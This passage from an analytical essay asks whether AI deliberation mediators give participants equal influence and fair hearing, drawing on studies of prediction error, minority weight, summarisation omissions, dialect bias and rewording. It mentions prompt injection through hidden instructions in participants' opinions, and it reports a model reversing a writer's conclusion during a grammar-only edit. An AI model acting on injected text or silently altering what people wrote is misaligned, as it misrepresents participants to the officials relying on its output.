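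Drafts do respond to what particular people write. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, tested this on the predecessor of the Habermas Machine. They sometimes left one or two of a group's five opinions out of the drafting without telling anyone, then asked all five people to rate the statement. People whose opinions were left out agreed with it less, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, though they thought it about as well written. The model was therefore doing more than producing text that anyone would like. Still, half a point is a modest drop for people who had no input at all, and the experiment cannot show whether the model gives equal weight to the opinions it does receive.

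Small practical choices also affect who has a say. Bakker and colleagues shuffled the opinions each time the model wrote a draft, so that nobody's opinion always came first. But if a participant didn't finish writing within five minutes, the model drafted without that person's opinion.

*Habermolt* tests one possible fix, which is to ask a model to write drafts for minorities. Habermolt is a public platform on which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users, and the paper compares ten ways of turning the same opinions into one statement, across ten deliberations. In one method, a model wrote 15 drafts, with instructions to favour distinctive minority positions, and the agents ranked them. For each agent, two AI judges then compared the winning draft with a statement written in a single step and decided which better represented that agent's user. The winning draft was preferred in 14 per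 cent of the first judge's clear verdicts and 23 per cent of the second's. The platform's usual method, in which agents write their own drafts and the Schulze method picks one, was preferred to the single-step statement in 62 and 93 per cent respectively.

These figures do not show that the minority drafts served minorities badly. The scores are averaged over all agents, so a statement that a few strongly like and the rest dislike will score low, and no humans rated the statements. The problem is probably that a ballot made up mostly of distinctive positions leaves the group with nothing to agree on. Minorities need drafts they can support, along with drafts that others can support too.

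### One wrong prediction

Now suppose the drafts are good. The machine has written three statements about housing, and five residents would rank them as follows.

| Resident | Actual ranking | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Tom | A, C, B | A, C, B |
| Ruth | A, B, C | B, A, C |
| Joan | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| Sam | B, C, A | B, C, A |

On the actual rankings, A beats B by three to two and C by four to one, so A wins. The model makes one error, predicting from Ruth's paragraph that she would rank B above A. B now beats A by three to two and C by four to one, so B wins. The system counts every predicted ballot once, yet Ruth's helps defeat the statement she liked best. Priya and Tom also lose, although the model predicted their rankings correctly. If the model had instead wrongly put A at the top of Sam's ballot, A would still have won, by a larger margin.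 Errors do the most damage in closely divided groups, which are also the groups that most need a mediator.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how often a model makes such errors. It tested GPT-4o, a newer model than the one in the Habermas Machine. GPT-4o received a person's written answers to a survey on abortion and their ratings of four statements, then predicted their rating of a fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When a person had rated two statements differently, the model ordered them correctly 87 per cent of the time.

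That sounds high, but a group's result depends on several predictions at once. Let $p$ be the chance that the model correctly predicts any one resident's choice between A and B, and suppose that its errors are independent. With three residents for A and two for B, the chance that A wins the predicted vote is

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)(1-p^2) + 3p(1-p)^4$$

The three terms cover the cases in which the model is right about all three of A's supporters, two of them, or only one. In the last two cases, A wins only if the model is also wrong about enough of B's supporters. At 87 per cent accuracy, the three terms add up to about 73 per cent, so the statement that most of the group would have chosen loses roughly one time in four.

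The Habermas Machine could do better or worse than this. Its reward model had special training that GPT-4o lacked, but it works from only a short paragraph written in five minutes. Participants in the abortion survey spent a median of 26 minutes writing. Fish and colleagues also found that most of GPT-4o's mistakes involved statements that people had rated only one step apart. Drafts that one model writes from the same five opinions are likely to receive similarly close ratings.

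Errors that affect everyone equally make the system less accurate without favouring anybody. Equal say is more at risk if the model predicts some people's preferences more accurately than others'. Suppose three participants support A and two support B, and the model is 65 per cent accurate for A's supporters and 90 per cent accurate for B's. The majority then loses the predicted vote about 64 per cent of the time. If the accuracies are reversed, it loses about 13 per cent of the time.

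Some evidence suggests that accuracy varies between people. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had language models imitate individual people's judgments of how helpful and harmless AI answers were, and found that people whose judgments diverged from the consensus were harder to imitate. If that carries over to political statements, the model's predictions will be wrong most often for dissenters, to whom an equal vote matters a great deal. Tessler, Evans and colleagues also expect accuracy to vary with people's backgrounds, including the dialect or language they write in.

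Data cleaning may add to the problem. Bakker and colleagues trained their reward model only on people who gave similar ratings when they saw the same statement twice, which removed about a third of the participants. They also dropped every pair of statements that a person had rated within a point of each other. Both steps improve the training, but they mean the model learned mostly from people with steady views and clear preferences.

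### What the participants' own votes can repair

Participants in the Habermas Machine study ranked the shortlist themselves, which can completely undo the effect of a bad prediction. If both A and B reach the shortlist, A wins the residents' vote by three to two, and the mistake about Ruth doesn't affect the result.

The repair fails if A never reaches the shortlist. Each place on the shortlist has its own drafts and its own simulated election, so a statement like A may get several chances, which protects the group against bad luck in the drafting. It offers much less protection against a misreading of Ruth, because every election uses the same model and the same paragraph. If the model is wrong about what she cares about, it will probably be wrong in the same way each time, and statements resembling B could take every place.

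Ruth has another opportunity in her critique, where she can explain what B lacks. The reward model takes the critique into account when it predicts her second set of rankings. But she hasn't seen A, so to use this opportunity well she has to work out from B alone what she would have preferred.

How much this matters depends on how much the hidden election contributes. In the 2024 study, it raised endorsement more than any other part of the system did. In the earlier system, Bakker and colleagues found that fine-tuning the drafting model on well-rated examples had a larger effect. It raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49 per cent, while adding predicted preferences to choose among drafts raised them by about 13 per cent. On topics far from the training data, the effects were closer, at about 42 and 30 per cent. The systems differ in several respects, so the results need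 not conflict. Neither set of experiments measured equality, so they can show that the election makes people happier with the statement on average, but not which people it makes happier.

### Adding up scores or counting rankings

The last place equality can fail is the rule that combines individual predictions into one result. The 2022 and 2024 systems use different rules, but critics sometimes treat them as the same.

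The 2022 system worked with predicted scores. For each draft it estimated how strongly each person would agree, and it combined the estimates with a social welfare function, a formula that economists use to turn individual benefits into a measure of how well a group is doing. Bakker and colleagues considered a whole family of these:

$$W_\alpha=\left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

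Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s predicted agreement, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality. When $\alpha$ is 0, the formula gives the plain average, which is the utilitarian version. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes the Bernoulli–Nash function, which multiplies the scores together and takes the $n$th root. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, only the lowest score counts. This version is called Rawlsian, after John Rawls's concern for the worst off.

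The choice can change the winner. Take two drafts and five people:

| Draft | Predicted agreement | Average | Bernoulli–Nash | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1 |
| Y | 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4 |

The average favours X, which four people like and one detests. The other two functions favour Y.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that fairness in the Habermas Machine follows a "utilitarian logic", in which the machine picks the statement with the highest average expected agreement. That describes the main version of the 2022 system. The 2024 system combines participants' rankings instead of adding up their scores, so a mild preference for one statement over another counts as much as a passionate one.

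Correcting the mistake does not make the newer system treat minorities better. In the table, four people prefer X to Y and one prefers Y, so X wins the ranked vote however strongly that one person objects. Palomo Hernández also objects more broadly that both systems take people's preferences as given and look for a text that satisfies them, whereas deliberation should give people room to reflect on what they ought to want.

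In experiments, the choice of rule has made little difference. Bakker and colleagues generated statements under the utilitarian, Bernoulli–Nash and Rawlsian functions and had people rate them. They found no reliable difference in either the average rating or the lowest. The only statistically significant comparison was the opposite of what one would expect, with the least satisfied member rating the utilitarian statements higher than the Rawlsian ones. The researchers suspect that choosing by the average was already helping dissenters. The drafts may also have been too similar, or the predictions too rough, for any rule to make much difference. Habermolt's developers found something similar when they replaced the Schulze method with another way of scoring the same rankings. Win rates fell only from 62 to 57 per cent with one judge and from 93 to 88 with the other.

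The counting rule may matter less than the drafts and the predictions, even though the claim of equal weight rests on it and outsiders can check it most easily. A council that wanted to know whether its residents had an equal say would learn more by examining the other two.

### How much weight did minorities have?

Tessler and colleagues tried to measure influence from the text. They used an embedding model that turns a passage into a list of 768 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question, they embedded one sentence that agreed with a proposal and one that disagreed, and drew a line between the two. They could then find where each participant's opinion and the group statement fell along that line.

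The next step was to ask what mixture of majority and minority opinions would best reproduce the statement's position. In simplified form,

$$s=(1-w)\,M+w\,m$$

where $s$ is the position of the statement, $M$ and $m$ are the average positions of the majority and the minority, and $w$ is the minority's weight. If the majority sits at 1 and the minority at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

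On average, minorities had weight in proportion to their size in the first statements. They made up 29 per cent of their groups and had a weight of 0.29. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement tends to please the majority, members of the minority then object, and the revision moves towards them.

No rule in the system guarantees a proportional result. If the choice is between a draft that only the majority likes and one that only the minority likes, the majority's draft wins and the minority has no weight. The proportional figure must therefore result from the kind of drafts the model writes, and perhaps from how willing people in the majority are to rank a compromise highly. Both could change with a different model or a more hostile group.

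The measure also leaves out a good deal. Positions on the line correlated at 0.64 with people's own ratings of the proposal, so they accounted for about 41 per cent of the variation in those ratings. The line captures how far a text leans towards yes or no, but not the reasons it gives. Suppose two residents in the minority oppose a housing plan, one because of rents and the other because of a park. A statement that discussed only the park could still give the pair a respectable joint weight. A text at 0.71 might also set out the minority's case properly, or it might state the majority's view in a lukewarm way. Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that common ground often consists of new framings that no simple mixture of the original opinions would contain.

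An average of 0.29 can hide large differences between groups, including some in which the statement left out the minority's view. Closeness also doesn't measure influence, since a resident whose view happens to lie near the middle will find the statement close to her opinion even if her opinion had no effect on it. To measure influence, researchers would have to change one person's opinion and see how much the statement changed. The 2022 experiment with omitted opinions comes closer to that than the embeddings do.

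Tessler and colleagues also counted how often each side gained supporters. Of 1,047 rounds, 803 began with some disagreement. Across the three main experiments, the initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the initial minority in 20 to 26 per cent. The researchers rightly take this as a sign that minority views could still gain ground. But a majority has more members to lose, so minorities should have grown more often than majorities if everybody had been equally likely to switch sides. Unless people who began undecided explain the difference, members of the minority must have been considerably more likely to switch than members of the majority.

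### Is extra weight for a minority unfair?

After the critiques, 29 per cent of the people had 36 per cent of the weight. Per head, that gives each member of a minority about 1.4 times the weight of a member of the majority:

$$\frac{0.36/0.29}{0.64/0.71}\approx 1.4$$

Taken literally, this breaks equal say, and someone in the majority could fairly ask why her view moved the text less than her neighbour's.

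The best answer is that everyone had the same opportunity to criticise the first statement, and members of the minority probably had more to criticise. Peter holds that political fairness concerns equal opportunity to take part, and that people who use the same opportunity differently may end up with different amounts of influence. The votes at the end of a round support this answer. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time, too often for the preference to have come from minorities alone. Many people in the majority evidently accepted the concession, so it looks more like the result of argument than of giving the minority extra votes.

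Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out that a designer could also write the counting rule to give some participants extra weight. That would need a different defence, which Estlund would accept more readily than Peter would.

Giving dissenters extra weight could be justified as restoring influence they lose if the model misreads them more often, but it would be crude compensation. It would also give more power to members of the minority whom the model already understands, and it would do nothing for Ruth, who belongs to the majority. If the predictions are the problem, it makes more sense to improve them.

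### Gaming the vote

The Habermas Machine depends on participants being sincere, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that people who misrepresent their opinions could skew the result.

Counting rankings has an advantage here over averaging scores. Suppose four people rate statement X at 5 and statement Y at 4, while Nadia's honest ratings are 4 and 6. X wins with an average of 4.8 to Y's 4.4. If Nadia instead rates X at 1, its average falls to 4.2 and Y wins. With ranked ballots, exaggerating would not help her, because she already ranks Y above X.

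People can still get a result they prefer by lying about their rankings. Suppose that, of seven people, three prefer the statements in the order B, A, C; two prefer A, B, C; and two prefer C, A, B. If everyone ranks honestly, A wins, beating B by four to three and C by five to two. But if B's three supporters falsely rank A last, submitting B, C, A, then C beats A by five to two, B beats C by five to two, and A still beats B by four to three. The Schulze method resolves this cycle by setting aside the narrowest win, A's over B, so B wins.

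Participants could do this openly when they rank the shortlist. In the hidden election, they would have to write opinions that led the model to predict the ballots they wanted, which is much harder. Tessler, Evans and colleagues doubt that this complexity will protect the system for long, because people who use it repeatedly may learn what works. An organised group that took part in every consultation would then have more say than a resident who took part once and wrote what she thought.

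A participant could also attack the drafting model through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the model inside an opinion. Fish and colleagues warn that systems like theirs need protection against this before anyone uses them for important decisions.

### Correcting the predictions

Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest the most direct remedy, which is to let people see and correct their predicted rankings. Ruth would see B ranked above A and swap them.

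Checking a ballot would take a lot of reading. Group statements in the comparison with human mediators averaged 126 words, so 64 drafts would total about 8,000 words, for a round that lasts 15 minutes. People may also not bother to check. On Habermolt, users can edit the opinions that their agents write for them, but only 8 of the 91 users with an agent hosted there had ever done so. Habermolt users were usually absent when their agents acted, so participants in a live session might be more attentive. But if only some people check their ballots, they gain an advantage over the rest.

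A more practical version would ask participants for help only where it could matter. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that the system could ask a participant a clarifying question when their preferences are unclear. Ruth would only need to be asked whether she prefers A or B.

Another remedy is to account for the uncertainty in each prediction. Suppose a model assigns three people a 55 per cent chance each of preferring B to A, and two people a 95 per cent chance each of preferring A to B. If each person is counted as preferring their more likely choice, B wins by three to two. But if the predictions are independent, these probabilities imply a 79 per cent chance that most of the group prefers A.

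Choosing A is the better bet, but it gives participants less equal influence. The three people whose preferences are hard for the model to predict have very little effect on the calculation, because their probabilities are close to even. The two whose preferences it predicts with confidence determine the result. If people with unusual views or writing styles are harder to predict, this method makes the result more accurate on average while giving them even less say. Tessler, Evans and colleagues recommend allowing for uncertainty but admit that doing so does not fully deal with bias in the reward model. Uncertainty estimates are more useful for deciding which participants to ask.

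Better predictions would avoid the tradeoff. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a reward model that treats a person's preferences as a weighted sum of general features that it learns from many people:

$$r_i(s)=\sum_k w_{ik}\,\phi_k(s)$$

Each $\phi_k(s)$ measures a feature of statement $s$, and $w_{ik}$ is how much that feature matters to person $i$. Once the model has learned the features, it can adapt quickly to a new person by estimating their weights, even if nobody in the training data had the same preferences. Its advantage over other models depended on how much disagreement the training data contained. A mediator built this way might ask each participant to rate a few sample statements before the discussion, so it could infer Ruth's preferences from her ratings as well as her one paragraph.

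### Several statements instead of one

Fish and colleagues take a different approach, which they call generative social choice. They work out what a voting procedure could guarantee if a language model answered certain questions perfectly, and then test how well a real model answers them. Their procedure produces several statements, so that different parts of a group can each have one that expresses their view.

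Their guarantee is called balanced justified representation. Take $n$ participants and a slate of $k$ statements, and match each participant to one statement so that every statement has about $n/k$ people. Let $u_i(a)$ be how well statement $a$ captures person $i$'s view, and $\omega(i)$ the statement matched to that person. The slate meets the standard if some such matching leaves no group $S$ of at least $n/k$ people with a common complaint. They have one if there is a statement $a$ and a level of satisfaction $\theta$ such that

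$$u_i(a)\ge\theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(\omega(i))<\theta \quad\text{for every person } i \text{ in } S$$

Suppose a slate of five statements must represent 100 residents, one for every 20 people, and 40 of them would rate a statement on rent control excellent. If 20 or more of those 40 are instead represented by statements they consider less than excellent, they have a complaint and the slate fails. A group of 15 is too small to have a claim, even if all its members agree.

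The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. It looks for a statement that a group of 20 residents would all rate highly, scoring each candidate by the lowest rating among the 20 residents who would like it most. It adds the highest-scoring statement to the slate, sets those 20 residents aside, and repeats the search among the remaining 80. Fish and colleagues prove that this satisfies the standard for every statement anyone could write, as long as the model predicts ratings perfectly and always finds the best statement.

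In August 2024 they tried it with GPT-4o and 100 US residents, on abortion. Of the five statements, three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it to be legal in cases of special hardship. The researchers then recruited another 100 people and matched 20 to each statement. Of these 100 people, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". The researchers chose the matching to maximize the average rating, which inflates the result. Simply asking GPT-4o for five statements did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well".

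The two slates differed more clearly when the researchers looked for groups with a shared complaint, which would have needed 20 people to count as a violation. Using the statements from the rival slate as alternatives, they found at most 5 people with a shared complaint against the researchers' slate and at most 9 against the simple one.

The proof assumes perfect predictions. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) extends it to imperfect ones. Roughly, if no predicted rating is off by more than $\beta$ and no generated statement falls short of the best by more than $\delta$, a guarantee still holds with a slack of $2\beta+\delta$, plus some allowance in how large a group must be to have a claim. GPT-4o's average error was 0.93, so $\beta$ must be at least that large, which makes $2\beta$ almost two points or more on a seven-point scale.

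Fish and colleagues therefore advise people to "trust, but verify." In important cases, participants would vote on statements that other participants had written, alongside the machine's, before the group adopted a slate. If the votes on one of those statements revealed a large enough group with a shared complaint, the slate would fail. This would let participants put forward their own text and show that the machine had missed it, which the Habermas Machine's protocol does not allow.

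A town council, however, usually needs one housing policy. With a single statement, $k$ is 1, and only a group of all $n$ participants is large enough to claim it. The guarantee then excludes a statement only if everyone prefers some alternative, so it does not protect a minority. A slate can show the council that a fifth of its residents hold a view it might have overlooked, but the council must still decide how much that view should count in the policy.

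## Are all participants heard equally as sources of knowledge?

A resident can have her share of influence over a group statement that still misreports what she said. Equal hearing concerns a step before influence, in which her view has to be understood and given due credit.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker named two ways this step can go wrong. In testimonial injustice, people give a speaker less credit than she deserves because of prejudice about who she is. An example is an officer who doubts a tenant's report of damp because of her accent. In hermeneutical injustice, a person cannot make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because the shared concepts for it are missing. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) describes these concepts as resources for interpreting one's own life. Fricker's best-known case is sexual harassment, which women struggled to explain before the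 phrase existed.

Fricker had human listeners in mind, and it is debatable whether a language model can be prejudiced. But a procedure fails the test of equal hearing if the same report counts for less when a different sort of person makes it, whether or not prejudice is the cause.

### Whose words does the group use?

Many deliberative democrats think discussion treats people as equals when each speaker's influence matches the strength of her reasons. They therefore favour norms that guard against prejudice and give every argument fair consideration. In *Democratic Equality Beyond Deliberation*, Pottle (2025) argues that such norms are not enough, because people enter a discussion with concepts they have absorbed from news, politics, social media and entertainment.

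Every concept draws attention to some things and away from others. People revise a concept when it clashes with their experience. But to change a shared concept, they have to persuade others, including those for whom the old one works well, and disadvantaged groups have less voice in the institutions that spread ideas. As a result, shared concepts come to fit the lives of advantaged groups best. Claims that use these concepts sound like common sense, while speakers who don't use them must explain themselves before they can argue.

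Pottle's example is the American debate over the death penalty. Researchers attribute part of the fall in support to the argument that courts sometimes condemn innocent people. That argument succeeded without challenging the assumption that punishment is for retribution, so anyone who argues for rehabilitation still starts at a disadvantage. Fairer speaking rules would not remove that disadvantage. Pottle wants to reform the institutions that spread the concepts, for example by making news non-profit.

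Pottle was writing about mass media, but the argument applies more strongly to a model that drafts a group's text, because the model learned its phrasing from much of the same public writing and chooses every word of the draft. In a meeting, a tenant can keep using her own term until others take it up, but with the Habermas Machine she can only propose it in her opinion or critique and hope that the next draft includes it. Training may add to the problem, since the volunteers whose ratings shaped the drafting model probably preferred framings they already knew.

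A model could also help by supplying a phrase for something a resident can describe only in pieces, because its training text covers people from more walks of life than any council officer has met. Studies would need to measure how often models do this and how often they substitute official language instead.

*DOCKET* (2026) gives some discouraging evidence from US rulemaking, in which agencies must invite public comments and answer the significant ones. Among human commenters, companies wrote mainly about costs, law firms about agencies' legal powers and unions about safety, so it took all of them to cover the full set of concerns. When language models wrote comments, 60 per cent of their claims were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent for people, and claims from experience almost disappeared, at 0.8 per cent. Models clearly tend to leave out experience when writing for an official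 setting, though a model given residents' own words may do better than one writing from scratch.

### One comment and two summaries

The following comment and both summaries are invented. The council has asked residents about building more flats on the edge of town.

| Invented text | Wording |
|---|---|
| Comment | I clean offices nights and finish at 4. Council moved us to the new flats past the ring road and there's no bus till 6, so I sit in a doorway two hours. My girl gets herself up for school. I'm not against new flats. Just don't put anyone else out there till a bus runs. |
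| Unfaithful summary | The respondent opposes development beyond the ring road and calls for greater investment in public transport and childcare. |
| Faithful summary | A night cleaner rehoused beyond the ring road waits two hours for the first bus. The cleaner accepts new flats but wants nobody else moved there until a bus runs after the night shift. |

The unfaithful summary is fluent and sounds neutral, but it presents a condition as opposition, leaves out the hours that make the problem serious, turns an account of one person's night into a general demand, and invents a request for childcare. The faithful summary omits the daughter, as any summary must omit something, but it keeps the cleaner's position and the experience behind it.

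A council reading the unfaithful version might file it under "public transport" with requests for quicker morning trains. If the council then paid for more rush-hour buses, it could believe it had answered the cleaner, who would still be sitting in the doorway even though their vote had counted equally. This is a small example of Pottle's problem, because people who work in the daytime probably drew up the category.

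### Views that go missing

The largest test of whether summaries leave people out is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which compares 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on US tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each writer whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Each model then summarised all 1,000 opinions on each question. A smaller model, which the researchers had trained on human ratings, scored from 0 to 1 how well the summary captured each opinion.

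Every model represented self-described minorities less well than everyone else. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models were only 0.05 to 0.1 apart on this measure.

The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as one that welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race. These opinions scored about 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. For opinions picked at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002. The overlap between people who felt they were in a minority and people who wrote something unusual was under 10 per cent. Models therefore underrepresented both people who wrote hesitantly and people who reasoned in an uncommon way.

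The judge agrees only moderately with human raters, with a correlation of about 0.48, and it may misread unusual opinions. Some gap is also unavoidable, because one sentence can cover 200 people who complain about prices, while a man who uses AI to brew kombucha needs a sentence to himself. Participants can be heard equally without getting equal space. But a rare comment can reveal a mistaken assumption, such as the planners' belief that every household has a car, and a summariser that favours common patterns is likely to miss it.

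The order of the opinions made no meaningful difference, so coming last did not disadvantage anyone. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose to about 100 and then levelled off. The Habermas Machine's groups of five are small enough to mention everyone, so omission is mainly a risk in the large consultations that AI is supposed to make possible.

Governments already use models for such consultations. The Incubator for AI, a UK government unit, built Consult to sort responses by theme and reports its own test of the tool in *Consult Evaluation* (2025). The tool proposes a list of themes, officials edit the list, and a language model assigns themes to each response. In the main phase of the test, which used a consultation on disability benefits, reviewers checked 70,738 responses and left the assigned themes unchanged in 73 per cent of them. In an earlier test, on a Scottish consultation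 about cosmetic procedures, the figure was 60 per cent, according to the official page *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*.

The reviewers corrected the tool's output by adding 19,047 themes and removing 6,498, or about 27 additions and 9 removals per 100 responses. The tool therefore missed a point about three times as often as it credited someone with a point they had not made. Its accuracy was no different for people who reported a disability, which is good evidence that it did not misread their responses more often than other people's.

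Incubator for AI also reports that Consult agreed with reviewers more than reviewers agreed with each other. Reviewers' themes matched each other's exactly for 65 per cent of responses. The study design made higher agreement with the tool likely, because reviewers saw its themes before choosing their own. If two reviewers independently left the tool's themes unchanged 73 per cent of the time, both would do so for only 53 per cent of responses. They would have to make the same edits to many of the other responses to agree with each other as often as each agreed with the tool. Reviewers also spent a median of 19 seconds on a response, so they may have accepted some themes that they would not have chosen unprompted.

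The evaluation provides the least evidence about rare views. Correcting the tool's mistakes hardly changed the ranking of themes, but the ranking excluded any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses to a question. Reviewers marked 4.5 per cent of responses, or about 3,200, as containing a point that no theme covered. The unit reasonably concludes that the list had missed nothing common, but a comment like the night cleaner's could easily be among the 3,200.

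### From a story to a position

Participants can easily check whether their comment was left out, but rewording is harder to detect. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories from sources such as Reddit and oral histories. All three models used fewer first-person pronouns and contractions than the originals, and replaced explicit causal links with more abstract language. Instructions to preserve the author's voice made these changes 32 per cent smaller but did not alter their direction.

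In the cleaner's comment, the word "so" connects the timetable to the doorway. Rewording the comment as "inadequate transport provision" would keep the topic but lose that reasoning, leaving other residents with nothing specific to check or answer.

van Nuenen found that the rewrites stayed close to the originals in content. On a scale where unrelated texts scored 0.22, the average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.90. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, reached a less comforting conclusion. They gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, together with an expert's feedback, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students' revisions were small and went in various directions. The models' were larger and pulled the essays the same way, even when the instruction was only to correct the grammar.

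Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed writers' conclusions. One student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. When asked to edit the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the claim, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The two studies are compatible because similarity scores mostly reflect subject matter. A sentence and its reversal share nearly all their words, so a high score cannot show that a speaker's position was preserved.

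The same researchers asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a language model. Essays by people who had the model write much of the text were neutral 68.9 per cent more often than essays by people without one, and contained about half as many pronouns. People chose how much to use the model, so those with weak opinions may have relied on it more. Heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice but were about as satisfied with them as the other group. A participant's satisfaction with a text is therefore poor evidence that it expresses her views.

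A mediator that aims for agreement is particularly at risk of drifting towards neutrality, because people endorse a statement more easily once its contentious points are removed. The mediator may also add material, as the Habermas Machine did in the session on compulsory voting. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that people need assurance that statements faithfully reflect what participants wrote, and propose providing it with tools that inspect a model's workings. A simpler check would be to require a source for each claim in the draft, which would have exposed the childcare demand in the invented summary.

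### The same words from a different speaker

Testing for testimonial injustice requires keeping the content fixed while changing the apparent speaker. Sociolinguists have long done this by playing listeners the same message in two accents. Hofmann and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2024 and found that the models associated African American English with more negative traits than standard American English. Neither larger models nor training on human feedback removed the bias. Also in 2024, Fleisig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reply to writers of ten varieties of English. Native speakers judged replies to less prestigious varieties more condescending than replies to more prestigious ones.

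More recent tests find that the problem persists, though its size varies. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, put 260 sentences into four varieties of English and gave them to ten open-weight models, which anyone can download. They measured how likely each model was to apply various adjectives to the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. Negative adjectives were on average about 17 per cent more likely for African American English than for standard American English, and about 13 per cent more likely for Nigerian Pidgin. For Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige, negative adjectives were less likely than for standard American English.

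These effects are small, only modestly larger than the differences that appeared when the researchers swapped trivial facts, such as whether a person liked red or blue. Some results don't look like a stereotype, since Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely. But all ten models linked African American English to more negative adjectives for roommates. The study measured probabilities, and a small difference in probability may not change a decision.

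In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found larger effects when models gave explicit ratings. They tested three models released in 2024 on 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one of each pair in African American English. When the models rated tweets one at a time, they scored the African American English versions as moderately less articulate. The bias generally grew when a model saw both versions together, and for DeepSeek-V3 the average effect rose by 52 per cent. Training one model to give both versions equal scores reduced the gap on some traits and widened it on others.

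The side-by-side result is more relevant to drafting, because the Habermas Machine's drafting model receives the whole group's opinions at once. Its reward model takes them one at a time, but it may be less accurate on some dialects. Research reviewed in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major training datasets, and that reward models are on average 4 per cent less accurate on texts in it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that all six models it tested were more likely to continue such texts in standard English than in the dialect.

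None of these studies shows that a mediator gives less space to dialect speakers' views in a group statement. A model could rate a comment as inarticulate and still summarise it correctly. The nearest evidence comes from *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025). Rickman took records describing the needs of 617 older people in London, created a male and a female version of each, and had models summarise both. Summaries by Google's Gemma described men's health problems more directly and played down women's needs more often. Those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference. Both models date from 2024, and the contrast suggests that unequal summaries are a fault of particular models that buyers can test for.

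A council could run the same test on an AI mediator by writing the same opinions in two varieties of English, or in fluent and second-language English, and comparing the statements the mediator produces. Researchers have paid little attention to such questions. Friess, Weinmann and Warné (2025), in *AI and Deliberation*, reviewed 171 articles on AI in online discussion, gathered in 2022, and found that 115 dealt with the quality of reasoning and far fewer with equality.

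### Can a mediator help people be heard?

People are often not heard equally in ordinary meetings, and one advantage of AI mediation is that it can keep participants anonymous. Participants in the Habermas Machine study could not see who had written what, so nobody could dismiss an opinion because of its author's age, job or accent. Anonymity may also prevent some "testimonial smothering", listed in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026), in which speakers say less because they expect a hostile reception.

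Anonymity hides a speaker's identity from the other participants, but the model can still see her writing style. Anonymity can also remove a good reason to believe her. If a cleaner knows about the buses because she works the night shift, a statement that omits her job makes her first-hand testimony read like one more opinion about transport. A mediator can leave out a person's name and address but keep the circumstances that show how she knows something.

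AI can also help participants understand official language. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes iDem, a European project that simplifies official texts for migrants, older people and people with intellectual disabilities. In a sample of European Parliament and United Nations documents, at least 92 per cent of sentences needed simplifying. The system can turn a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" into one about how long babies born in Scotland were expected to live. This removes a serious barrier, because people who cannot follow the question cannot be heard equally. Officials can also catch errors fairly easily by checking the simplified version against their own text.

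Sharoff would also use models in the other direction, to turn emotional or personal stories into the structured arguments that institutions expect. This is practical because officials often ignore contributions that break their conventions, and a resident with a problem today cannot wait for those conventions to change. But Pottle's argument suggests a drawback, since each translated story leaves officials no more used to stories than before.

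*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (Overney, Jiang et al., 2025) describes work with a US school district that was redrawing its attendance zones. An AI system combined 2,480 comments into 124 first-person stories, which people reviewed before publication. In an experiment, stories made up mostly of experiences earned more respect and trust across differences than stories made up mostly of opinions, although they didn't change readers' positions on diversity in education. Rewriting the cleaner's account of the night as a policy argument could therefore remove the part most likely to make others listen.

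Composite stories are flawed because each merges three to five quotations into a single narrator who never existed. Overney and colleagues linked every story to the original comments so that readers could check it, but only 12 per cent of users looked at the links. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) considers selecting a small set of participants' own statements instead. This avoids rewording but leaves out most people's words.

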